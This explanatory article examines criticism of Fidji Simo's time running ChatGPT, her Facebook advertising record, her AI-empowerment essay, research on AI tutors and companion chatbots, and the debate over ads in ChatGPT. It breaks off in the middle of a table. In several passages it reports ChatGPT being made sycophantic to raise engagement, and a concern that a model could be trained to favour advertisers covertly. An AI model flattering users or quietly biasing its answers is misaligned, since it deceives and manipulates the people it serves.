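# Criticism of Fidji Simo's empowerment message and her Facebook background

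## Who is Fidji Simo, and what did she do at Facebook and OpenAI?

Fidji Simo is a French technology executive who ran ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products from August 2025 until the spring of 2026. She presented artificial intelligence as a source of empowerment for everyone, most fully in a July 2025 essay. Her critics pointed to her ten years at Facebook, many of them spent building its advertising business, and asked whether ChatGPT under her would begin to compete for people's attention as Facebook does.

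### Career before OpenAI

Simo earned a management degree at the HEC Paris business school and worked at eBay for four years. According to Smith (2025), in *Instacart boss Fidji Simo was the first member of her family*, she joined Facebook in 2011 to help lead advertising in the News Feed, the stream of posts that users scroll through. In 2014 she became a director of product development and worked on advertising for mobile phones. By early 2019 she was the vice-president in charge of monetization, video and games. Digiday's March 2019 profile, *Fidji Simo, now in charge of Facebook's app*, credited her with helping to build an advertising business worth $55 billion.

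The profile marked her promotion to head of the whole Facebook app. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, had just given her the job, and in *A Note From Mark Zuckerberg* (2019) he singled out her leadership of the company's work on video and advertising. The new job covered the News Feed, groups, video, the Marketplace for second-hand goods and the ads in all of them. She held it for a little over two years, which was not short for that post, since her successor was the fourth person to run the app in four years, according to BusinessLIVE's *Instacart snaps up Facebook app head Fidji Simo as CEO* (2021).

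Simo left Facebook for Instacart, a grocery delivery company. She joined its board in January 2021, became chief executive that August and took the company public in September 2023. She also built an advertising business there, which Sara Fischer ranked among the biggest in retail outside giants such as Amazon and Walmart in Axios' *OpenAI names Instacart's Fidji Simo to run business side*. Critics who call Simo a Facebook executive tend to pass over these four years, though grocery ads make money differently from ads in a feed.

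### Her job at OpenAI

Simo joined OpenAI's board in 2024, while the company was rebuilding it after the previous board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that she would take a new post, CEO of Applications, reporting to Altman, who had returned as chief executive. She started in August.

She took charge of products, operations and finance. Altman kept strategy, research and safety, and as chief executive he still had authority over all her work. Simo's side of the company decided what the ChatGPT app offered and how it earned money, while the research side trained the models. Training and product design both affect how much a chatbot flatters users and prolongs conversations, so Simo was not solely responsible for ChatGPT's behavior in those months.

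Some observers read Simo's appointment as a sign that OpenAI would start selling ads. Axios reported that the company had promised fast revenue growth and would probably need ads, which it had not yet sold, to deliver it. By that account, OpenAI was under pressure to advertise before it appointed her.

In early April 2026 Simo told staff she was taking several weeks of medical leave. By then her title had changed to head of AGI deployment (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental task a person can). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took over the product organization, and three other executives divided the business side among them, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. On July 9 she announced that she would become a part-time adviser. She said this was because of a chronic illness from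 which recovery would take much longer than she had expected, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* (Ray, 2026).

Simo ran ChatGPT day to day for about eight months. After she left, Brockman kept the product business and OpenAI planned not to hire a replacement, according to CNBC reporting summarized in PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026).

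### How advertising turns attention into money

Much of the argument about Simo concerns engagement, which is how much people use a product, measured by minutes, clicks, messages or return visits. Time spent is the number of minutes a user spends in the product. Return visits record whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, and companies often publish them as a count of daily active users. Facebook's app had more than 1.88 billion daily active users when Simo left, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Appoints New Main App Boss After Instacart Poaches Simo* (2021). A product can have many return visits but little time spent, like a weather app that people open for ten seconds every morning.

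Facebook lives on feed advertising: ads placed in a stream of content and aimed by personal data, so that more scrolling means more ads sold. A user opens the app and scrolls. Every so often an ad takes the place of a post, and an advertiser pays for the slot. A day's revenue is then a simple product:

revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

In a hypothetical example, an app has one million daily users who each spend 30 minutes in it. They see one ad every two minutes, and advertisers pay one cent per ad. Each user sees 15 ads a day, so the company earns 1,000,000 × 15 × $0.01 = $150,000 a day. If a redesign, such as autoplaying video, keeps each user in the app for ten more minutes, each sees 20 ads and the company earns $200,000 a day. The extra ten minutes bring in $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year, without more users, more advertisers or a higher price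 per ad.

In real markets, the price of each slot tends to fall if the number of slots grows while advertisers' budgets stay the same. In this example, a fall from one cent to three quarters of a cent would wipe out the gain. But longer use also tells the company more about what each user likes, which helps it aim ads and keeps the price up. The other way to sell more slots is to show more ads per minute, which annoys people and may drive them off. This makes increasing the time people spend an attractive goal, though the calculation leaves out whether they were glad to have spent it.

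Intent-based advertising works on a different quantity. Here the company shows an ad when a user's request signals a wish to buy, as when someone types "running shoes" into a search engine, and revenue follows the number of such requests:

revenue = buying requests × ads per request × price per ad

In another invented example, one million users make a total of 300,000 buying requests a day, each request brings up one ad, and each ad earns 50 cents, which also comes to $150,000 a day. Ten more minutes per user add no revenue unless the user makes another buying request in that time. A shopper who finds the shoes in twenty seconds brings in as much revenue as one who browses for an hour. Instacart's ads are close to this kind, since people open the app to buy groceries.

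Intent-based ads weaken the incentive to capture attention but don't remove it. A user who comes back every day makes more buying requests over a year than one who comes back every month, so return visits still bring in revenue. The company also gains when a conversation drifts toward shopping. Whether a product with these ads tries to take up more of its users' time therefore depends on the measure of engagement.

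### The case against Facebook

Two of the main accusations from Simo's years at Facebook concern its feed-advertising business, which relies on users' time and personal data. Prosecutors and parents say that the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, increased the time users spent at the expense of children's health. They also say it misled people about the personal data used for targeted advertising.

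The complaint about minutes has led to the larger number of lawsuits. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, alleging that it deliberately built features that addict children, hid this from the public and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, adds the allegation that Meta continued despite what its researchers had told it. The investigation behind the suit followed reports, first in The Wall Street Journal in 2021, that the company knew of the harm Instagram can do to teenagers, especially girls.

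Four of the states took the case to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company cared about how often and how long people used its products, even where this damaged their well-being. If users step away, he told the court, "they are not going to make any money." His remark sums up the economics of feed advertising, though he is a critic of the company. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record on child safety in his testimony.

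The jury never weighed the two accounts, because within days Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Later reports put the settlement at up to $18 billion, with nearly every state and territory signing. Either figure is less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The terms are a better guide to Meta's business than the amount. Meta accepted a hard cap on the daily time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook, forced pauses, and an end to push notifications during school hours, which removes one of the prompts that produce return visits.

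Individual plaintiffs have had mixed results:

- In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, of which Meta's share was $4.2 million, as KQED reported. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July.
- A second Los Angeles test trial collapsed during jury selection. Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs in the last days of October, as told in Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), and Snap, the last defendant left, followed on November 2, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.
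- Thousands of similar suits by families, school districts and local governments are still pending in state and federal courts.

Courts have tested less of the evidence than readers might expect from the sums involved. One jury has found Meta negligent in designing an addictive product, and that verdict is under appeal. The settlements leave the facts undecided. Meta and the other companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict anyone.

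An outside developer used a personality quiz to harvest data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for more than 43 million violations of state law for misleading the public about how it handled such data, and in October the judge, Francis J. Mathew, set the penalty at $25 billion. Mathew wrote that Facebook had promised users that they controlled their data, and that "this was false." Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, also reports that the judge considered the deception intentional. Meta, which had argued for a penalty of at most $3.4 billion, is appealing.

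In the same trial, the state had less success with a broader charge that Facebook let misinformation and violent content spread while claiming to remove it. According to Claims Journal, the jury found that Meta had misled users about its handling of hate speech, but Schuettler reports that jurors rejected the claim that it had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

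### Which decisions were Simo's

As reported, none of these verdicts or settlements rests on a decision by Simo. The Los Angeles verdict concerned Instagram and YouTube, neither of which she ran. The lists of her duties at Facebook don't include the systems through which outside developers obtained user data. Facebook changed its feed to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions" before she took over the app, and in his 2019 note Zuckerberg credited that change to her predecessor, Will Cathcart.

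Her documented work is closer to the first accusation. A short biography, The Org's *Fidji Simo*, describes her as a core driver of Facebook's strategy for making money on phones and as head of the team that developed its mobile ad formats. It also credits her with making video central to the app, "from rolling out videos that autoplay in News Feed" to launching Facebook Live, for live streaming, and Watch, a video section. Chain Store Age used nearly the same words about mobile advertising when she moved to Instacart, so both probably drew on an official biography, and official biographies are generous with credit. But Zuckerberg's note and Bloomberg independently put her in charge of advertising or video, so the broad picture is not in doubt.

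At Facebook, which earned more the longer people watched, Simo helped introduce autoplay, a kind of design that plaintiffs now call addictive. The two teenagers in the second Los Angeles case blamed their compulsive use on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and said they had joined the platforms other than YouTube at about the age of nine. Going by their ages, that was around 2017 for one and 2019 for the other, while Simo was at Facebook. Several companies used autoplay, and this does not show that she meant it to be compulsive or knew of any research on its effect on children.

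Her authority also had limits. She reported directly to Zuckerberg when she became head of the app in 2019, and when she left in 2021, Zuckerberg and the chief product officer, Chris Cox, oversaw all of the company's apps. She ran the largest of them for two of its most criticized years, but the decision to rely on feed advertising was made before she took charge, and she could not have reversed it alone.

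## What does her empowerment essay claim, and does it hold up?

Simo published *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* on July 21, 2025, a few weeks before she started at OpenAI. She begins by saying that a new technology can either give more people the power to make good decisions and shape their own lives, or concentrate wealth and power among those who already have money, credentials and connections. She argues that the outcome for AI depends on the choices people make now about how to build and share it.

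Her answer is to make six things widely available, most of which the rich can already buy:

- Knowledge: a personal AI tutor on every subject.
- Health: lab results and diagnoses in plain language, second opinions, and daily nudges toward better habits.
- Creative expression: tools that turn an idea into an image, story or song without years of training.
- Economic freedom: help with starting a business and managing money.
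- Time: AI agents that take over chores such as planning a vacation.
- Support: a coach to talk to at any hour.

Simo draws much of her argument from her own life. When she fell ill with a poorly understood chronic disease, her specialists didn't talk to one another, so she hired a tutor from Stanford to teach her biology and genetics. Few patients can do that, and Simo says AI will make it unnecessary. At Instacart, she watched grocery delivery go from a luxury to something routine, and she expects many other services to follow.

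Simo concedes that the opportunities "won't magically appear on their own," that companies will hire fewer people, and that some jobs will disappear entirely, though she expects many new ones. She also treats the concentration of power as a serious danger. But all six of her remedies are forms of access to AI, and access doesn't determine who holds power. Someone who uses ChatGPT as a tutor, financial guide and coach gets useful help but also relies on one company, which sets the price and decides how the product behaves, and Simo doesn't discuss that reliance.

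Simo also doesn't mention advertising, privacy or how OpenAI would measure people's use of its products. She promises that AI will help people "regain control of their time and attention," but readers could hold her to that only if they knew which measure of engagement her teams would watch.

### Do people learn twice as much from an AI tutor?

Her boldest factual claim is that an AI tutor teaches people "twice as much" as a human tutor, with even bigger gains over a traditional classroom. The most likely source is a Harvard trial described in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues studied 194 students in an introductory physics course in fall 2023. In the first week, one group learned a topic in class while the other studied it at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped in the second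 week. Students averaged 4.4 points on tests after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The researchers reported that students gained about twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class, which implies a starting score of about 2.8 and gains of 1.6 and 0.8 points.

The trial compared an AI tutor with a class in which students worked on problems together and an instructor gave feedback, not with a human tutor. It covered only two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, and all the students were at Harvard. The researchers had given the AI the correct solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. Much of what a human tutor does requires knowing a lot about the student. Kestin told The Hechinger Report that AI was not yet good at anything that requires such knowledge, such as choosing an explanation that might work for a particular student.

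OpenAI has since described the trial correctly. Its back-to-school report *Learning Never Stops* (2026) compares the AI tutor with an "active-learning classroom" and calls the evidence on AI and learning "still early and mixed."

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) did compare AI tutors with human tutors and found them about equally effective. The study tested 2,383 students on questions like those in the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Between two tests, each student spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points compared with the videos, or up to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did 0.58 points better than AI tutors, well within the 4.09-point margin that the researchers counted as equivalent. The researchers could not establish equivalence for verbal questions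 alone. They work for a company, Handshake AI. They tested students right after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how much students remembered later.

In a British school trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils who worked with an AI tutor did 5.5 percentage points better at transferring what they had learned than pupils with human tutors, though the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Human tutors also supervised the AI, so the trial did not test it on its own.

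The difference in price is much larger than any difference in learning. Northcutt and colleagues put the going rate for a human tutor at $75 an hour. The cheapest AI tutor in their study matched the human tutors' gains for about seven cents of computing a session. If Simo had written that an AI tutor teaches about as well as a human for a thousandth of the price, these results would have supported her, at least for an hour of exam practice.

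Most students, however, use ordinary ChatGPT, which will also do their homework, rather than a chatbot with a tutor's instructions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half of them, chosen at random, use AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. The gains faded for students who had the AI write for them, but those students chose to use it that way and may have differed from the others in other ways. In a Turkish trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students, which OpenAI also cites, unrestricted AI lowered later unaided math scores by 17%. A version with hints designed by teachers largely avoided this drop.

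Simo goes further and predicts that AI tutors "will close the gap" between people with the resources to learn and people without them. For that to happen, disadvantaged students would have to gain more than the rest, and the evidence on this is thin:

- Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial in which AI suggested replies to human tutors of 1,000 elementary school students. Mastery of a topic rose by four percentage points overall and by up to nine among students whose tutors had lower ratings or less experience.
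- *Verified, not generated* (2026) points to experiments in customer support and professional writing, where AI helped the weaker workers most. For studying, though, it predicts the reverse when students have to screen AI material themselves.
- A contributor to Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive* predicted in 2023 that AI would transform learning for motivated children and be "mere meh" for the unmotivated.

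### The survey figures

Simo also cites a 2024 OpenAI study in which 90% of users said ChatGPT helped them understand complex ideas more easily. Such impressions are some evidence of a benefit. When Contractor and Reyes asked students to guess how much AI had changed their scores, those who had used it came close to the measured effect, while the others overestimated it. But the 90% figure doesn't show how much ChatGPT helped, and people it didn't help may have stopped using it before the study.

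Her figure for businesses, that people who run one alone launched it 70% faster with AI tools, is harder to check. She attributes it to a 2024 Shopify report. Shopify (2024) surveyed 13,337 of its merchants that year, and half of them planned to use AI to produce content. The published account of that survey doesn't include anything on how fast people launched a business, and the 70% figure remains untraced. Even if it is right, people who adopt AI tools early may also be quicker for other reasons, and a fast launch doesn't guarantee the income she writes about.

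### A coach who knows everything about you

The passage on support matters most for the later argument about attention. Simo has a business coach named Katia and jokes that everyone needs a "Katia in their pocket." She writes that ChatGPT can now play that role for many people, who already turn to it in grief, after career setbacks, or when their thoughts spiral at the end of the day. She says a therapist or human coach offers an hour a week or less, while an AI coach would be available all day and draw on its "full understanding of all aspects of your life." She adds that none of this is about replacing human connection.

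People would return to a coach like that often, and it would have an unusually complete record of each user. Facebook built its advertising business on the same two things. Simo sets no limit on how much people should use the coach or on what the company may do with what they tell the coach.

OpenAI already had evidence on the risks. Four months earlier, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had reported a trial run jointly by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a text version, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked). Questionnaires tracked loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot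 and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The differences were small. For each extra unit of daily use, dependence was 0.10 higher on a five-point scale and loneliness 0.03 higher on a four-point scale. Participants also chose how long to chat, so a bad month may have led some of them to use it more. The link with time was not one of the two questions the researchers registered in advance, which concerned voice and topic, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

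People were randomly assigned to conversation topics, and the comparison between those topics comes closest to Simo's coach. One personal prompt asked ChatGPT to help the user reflect on what they were most grateful for. With time held equal, people in the personal groups ended slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, by 0.03 points. They were also less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.06 points, and less prone to problematic use. These differences faded among people who talked for longer. In this study, confiding in ChatGPT did not by itself lead to dependence, which is a point in Simo's favor.

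The results for the engaging voice are more awkward for Simo. People used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that the voice users were less lonely and less dependent than the text users. But that adjustment favors the engaging voice, because its design makes people stay longer. The advantages also shrank with heavy use.

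Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also notes this weakness. Participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, whereas Simo was proposing far more constant use.

Studies with other comparison groups have mixed results. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot were clearly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days, though loneliness fell in both groups. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness chatbot fared better than students without one. In another study it covers, daily texting with an AI companion eased loneliness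 less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) concludes that the effects depend on users' circumstances and how they use the chatbot.

Simo's modest claim, that ChatGPT can help when nobody else is available, fits this research fairly well. Her idea of an all-day coach goes well beyond what these studies tested. The passage never mentions dependence, which is a real fault because she already sat on OpenAI's board and OpenAI researchers had co-written the MIT trial.

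### How people received the essay

There is little published criticism of the essay itself. Most coverage summarized it, as Crouse (2025) did in *OpenAI Memo* for the trade site eWeek. Constellation Research was friendly to the essay in *OpenAI's CEO of Applications pens intro missive* and took it as a sign that OpenAI wanted to become a "mass market AI coach."

Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Exec Has a Grand Plan to Make AI for Everyone* was more doubtful, warning that if access stayed behind a paywall, the wealthy would get the advanced tools and everyone else would fall behind. It also cited unnamed critics who say that promises of democratization tend to end in premium subscriptions and corporate control.

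The one detailed reply about power came from Vered Horesh, an executive at Bria, an AI vendor that trains its models only on licensed content. In *An Open Letter to Fidji Simo, Incoming CEO of Applications at OpenAI*, Horesh praised the essay warmly but credited Simo with a phrase that is not in it, "the greatest engine of empowerment in history." Horesh asked for models that outsiders can inspect and for a share of the proceeds for the artists, journalists and educators whose work goes into them. Bria would gain if the industry adopted such rules, but the objection is still a good one, because Simo writes at length about what users will receive and never about the people whose work the models learned from.

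The best defense of the essay is that cheap expertise is a real gain. A student who can't pay $75 an hour is choosing between an AI tutor and no tutor, and the AI tutor did clearly better than no tutor in the GRE study. Simo also qualified her promise with "If we get this right." That condition makes the essay more careful than its title, but also harder to refute, because she could blame any failure on bad choices.

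Simo wanted AI to be "affordable to everyone," but she doesn't say in her essay who would pay to run it. OpenAI later defended its ads as a way to widen access.

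## Will a former Facebook leader make ChatGPT compete for attention?

Critics who expected ChatGPT to become like Facebook gave two reasons. One is that Simo and the many other former Facebook employees at OpenAI will bring Facebook's habits to ChatGPT. The other is that advertising and growth targets will push ChatGPT, whoever leads it, toward design choices that raise engagement whether or not users benefit. OpenAI could address the first concern by hiring other people, but replacing Simo would do little about the second.

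### Facebook's people

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, gave the argument from Simo's background its catchphrase, "Facebookification," in October 2025. He used it to describe OpenAI on Search Engine's *Cocomelon For Adults* (2025), a podcast episode about the company's video app Sora. He said OpenAI started as a research lab, became perhaps the hottest startup in Silicon Valley and then drew staff from bigger companies, including Meta. Simo had worked on systems that kept people looking at feeds and the ads in them, and Newton said OpenAI had about 700 former Facebook employees. He saw the same shift in Sora, which looks like TikTok, and in Pulse, a daily set of personalized updates inside ChatGPT. He basically liked the idea of Pulse, but it was also a feed he could check every day, with notifications and an obvious place for ads.

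In *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era*, the technology news site The Information counted about 630 people who listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn and had previously worked for Meta, roughly a fifth of OpenAI's 3,000 staff. They had their own channel on OpenAI's messaging system.

The number is striking, but a LinkedIn profile shows only that someone worked at Meta, not whether that person designed feeds, maintained servers or did AI research. Newton himself said he didn't take all the former Meta employees for "Facebook true believers."

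Simo raised the subject herself at her first all-hands meeting, in the summer of 2025. She told staff that she wasn't interested in redoing her time at Meta and wanted to do things differently, two employees told The Information. Some people in the audience remained uneasy.

Simo was more specific in a WIRED interview that November. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025) quotes her as saying that Meta had not done well at "anticipating the risks that our products would create in society." She said OpenAI had the culture and priorities to address such risks up front. She had made mental health one of her first initiatives and overseen new parental controls for teenagers' accounts.

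This is a notable admission from a former head of the Facebook app, but it addresses a milder charge than the one Meta faced in court. The states alleged that Meta had carried on despite what its own researchers told it. A company can foresee a harm and still not fix it because the fix would cost money. Simo also told WIRED that new behaviors emerged every week with the features OpenAI launched, each of them "another safety challenge to address." So OpenAI, too, was discovering some of its risks after launch.

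Predicting Simo's conduct at OpenAI from her Facebook background alone is a guess, and she also spent four years at Instacart, whose ads depend much less on keeping people scrolling. The guess becomes more plausible if something at OpenAI rewards the skills she used at Facebook.

### Facebook's incentives

Newton wrote about those rewards in Platformer's *OpenAI’s platform play*, also from October 2025, observing that "it's easy to put users first before the revenue comes in." Altman told him that if OpenAI took payment to show people anything other than what it thought best, it would destroy their trust very fast. The risk of losing that trust gives OpenAI a real incentive to put users first, but it deters only abuses that users can notice.

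OpenAI also had reasons to want more engagement before it sold ads. In Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), Newton writes that the company made ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Engagement fell, and OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 trying to raise it again without bringing back the harm. In October, Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, told employees in a memo that the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Newton concluded that growth and engagement were increasingly "winning arguments" at headquarters. He discloses at the top of his columns that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

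The fullest case from incentives came from inside the company. Zoë Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI, guiding safety policies and helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned on February 9, 2026, the day OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* quote it at some length. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

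1. Advertising is not wrong in itself. Models are expensive to run, and ads bring in money.
2. People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships, and their beliefs about God and the afterlife, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda." OpenAI therefore holds an "archive of human candor that has no precedent."
3. Ads built on that archive could manipulate people "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent."
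4. Facebook made promises too. It told its early users that they would control their data and could vote on its policies, and it eroded those promises under pressure from its advertising business.
5. OpenAI is putting itself under the same pressure. Its first ads will probably follow its rules, but it is "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules."

She concludes that users need protections that OpenAI cannot withdraw when they become expensive. She uses Facebook as a precedent for what happens to companies, so her argument does not depend on Simo having worked there.

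The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. One company's history is a small sample, although courts and regulators have documented this one unusually well. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds the example of Google, whose search ads have grown more intrusive over the years, and predicts more pressure for fast revenue growth if OpenAI sells shares to the public. The third step is more speculative, because if nobody has the tools to understand this kind of manipulation, nobody has shown how well it works.

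According to The Decoder, Hitzig also alleged that OpenAI was already optimizing for engagement and had made the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. Newton, a critic of the company's direction, had written two months earlier that ChatGPT "to date has not been tuned for engagement." They may have meant different things, since a company can try to increase daily users without training its model to prolong conversations.

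### What Hitzig and others would do about it

OpenAI's defenders tend to argue that the company must either run ads or leave poorer people without good AI. Hitzig calls this a "false choice" and proposes three other options. OpenAI could use profits from one group of customers, such as businesses, to pay for the free service. It could accept independent oversight with real power over how it uses people's data, "not a blog post of principles." Or it could put the data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

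A subsidy would have to come from profits, but OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. How well oversight works depends on whether the company has to obey it. Meta set up an Oversight Board but, according to Gizmodo, routinely ignored it. A trust would bind OpenAI most firmly because the company could not change the terms alone, but OpenAI would have to give up control of one of its most valuable assets. SiliconANGLE calls the idea "perhaps wishful thinking."

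*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights two weeks before Hitzig resigned, focuses more on the answers than on the archive. If OpenAI trained a model to slightly favor advertisers' products, the label on the ad below the answer would still be accurate, but users could not detect the bias because they can't inspect the training. The center also doubts that ChatGPT can reliably recognize which of the billions of questions users ask are too sensitive for ads. It asks regulators to consider regular independent audits, a strict separation between the teams that work on ads and those that align the model with users' interests, and a ban on paid influence over answers.

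The center warns of something OpenAI could do but offers no evidence that OpenAI has done it. It also stretches Simo's remark that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying, which it takes as a hint of ads inside ChatGPT's answers. The mock-up in her post instead shows a labeled listing with a follow-up chat. Even so, being able to chat with an ad gives users another reason to stay. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, describes the general problem as the arrival of "a second customer," the advertiser, who has more money to spend than the user.

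### Simo's answers

Simo set out her position in January 2026, before the test began, in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). She listed five principles:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising to make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and labeled.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
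- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads, including a paid tier.
- Long-term value: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and users' trust comes before revenue.

She also said that during the test, OpenAI would not show ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. That keeps ads away from some of the most intimate conversations Hitzig worried about.

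OpenAI's privacy principle keeps conversations from advertisers, but the company itself uses the current conversation to choose which ad to show. The manipulation Hitzig describes could therefore happen even if advertisers never saw what the user wrote.

In an interview for the podcast ACCESS, recorded three days before Hitzig resigned, Simo said that the model doesn't know a conversation contains an ad unless the user asks about it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*). It then gives a neutral assessment and may well say that one advertised company is good and another is not. She accepted that some brands would hate this. Asad Awan gave a different account on the OpenAI Podcast, saying that if a user asks what an ad says, the model will answer that it doesn't know. On either account, a model that has no access to an ad can't tailor its answer to the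 ad. This is a good safeguard within a conversation, but it doesn't address training, where the NYU center sees the danger.

Simo also told ACCESS that ChatGPT's ads would be intent-based, much more like Google's than like the Facebook system she had helped build. This is her best reply to the argument from her Facebook background, because such ads give a company much less reason to prolong each visit. It is a weaker reply to Hitzig, who objects to how the archive may be used for ads.

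Finally, she said that ads would remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever." Heath thought the claim worth testing, since the company was considering a stock-market listing. Even if it proves true, ads could still shape the product that most people use, because the users who see them, those on the free and cheapest plans, make up most of the audience.

### The case for ads

Free users are also the best argument for advertising. In *Of course they're putting ads in AI* (2026), Bryan Kim of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that only 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay. That is 40 to 80 million people, a huge number for a subscription, but at least 720 million others don't pay. Programmers may find $200 a month cheap for what they get. People who want help with an email, or to know why the sky is blue, used to get good enough answers free from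 a search engine and won't start paying now. Kim argues that ads are the way to serve them, as they were for Google and Facebook, and that many people find well-targeted ads useful.

Altman, too, defends ads as a way to offer AI to people who can't afford a subscription. OpenAI says free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

Kim's firm, a16z, has money at stake. Less than two months after he published his essay, it co-led a $122 billion investment in OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round* (2026). Kim also ends the essay by inviting founders who are building advertising technology for AI to get in touch. None of this makes his arithmetic wrong, and his point about access is strong against anyone who wants no ads at all, though Hitzig doesn't hold that position.

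Kim is also less cautious than Simo about where ads might lead. Besides intent-based ads, he sees "plenty of opportunity" for Instagram-style ads, which would use the personal information and memories ChatGPT holds to anticipate what people want before they ask. He calls this a much harder problem but a far more lucrative one. Kim, an investor, is recommending almost exactly what Hitzig fears. Mobile Dev Memo, a trade publication on mobile advertising, defends ads as the best way for a company with billions of potential users to maximize revenue. Simo could not use that defense without giving up her fifth principle, which puts trust ahead of revenue.

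### Fewer minutes, more visits

OpenAI's promise most relevant to attention, not to optimize for time spent, came shortly before Simo started. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on August 4, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left "having done what you came for," and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions that day.

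The company added that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that they found ChatGPT useful. In a memo two months later, Turley went further and set a target for daily users.

In an invented example, a user spends less total time in ChatGPT but returns more often. A woman uses ChatGPT on ten days a month, for half an hour each time, to write reports. OpenAI then adds a morning briefing with a notification and lets the chatbot remember more about her life. Now she opens it on 28 days a month, for eight minutes each time. She asks it what to cook, how to answer her sister, and whether her boss's remark was an insult. Suppose a feed would earn one cent from an ad every two minutes, while intent-based advertising would earn 50 cents from a buying request on one in every ten days of use.

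| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Days of use a month | 10 | 28 |
| Minutes per day of use | 30 | 8 |
| Minutes a month | 300 | 224 |
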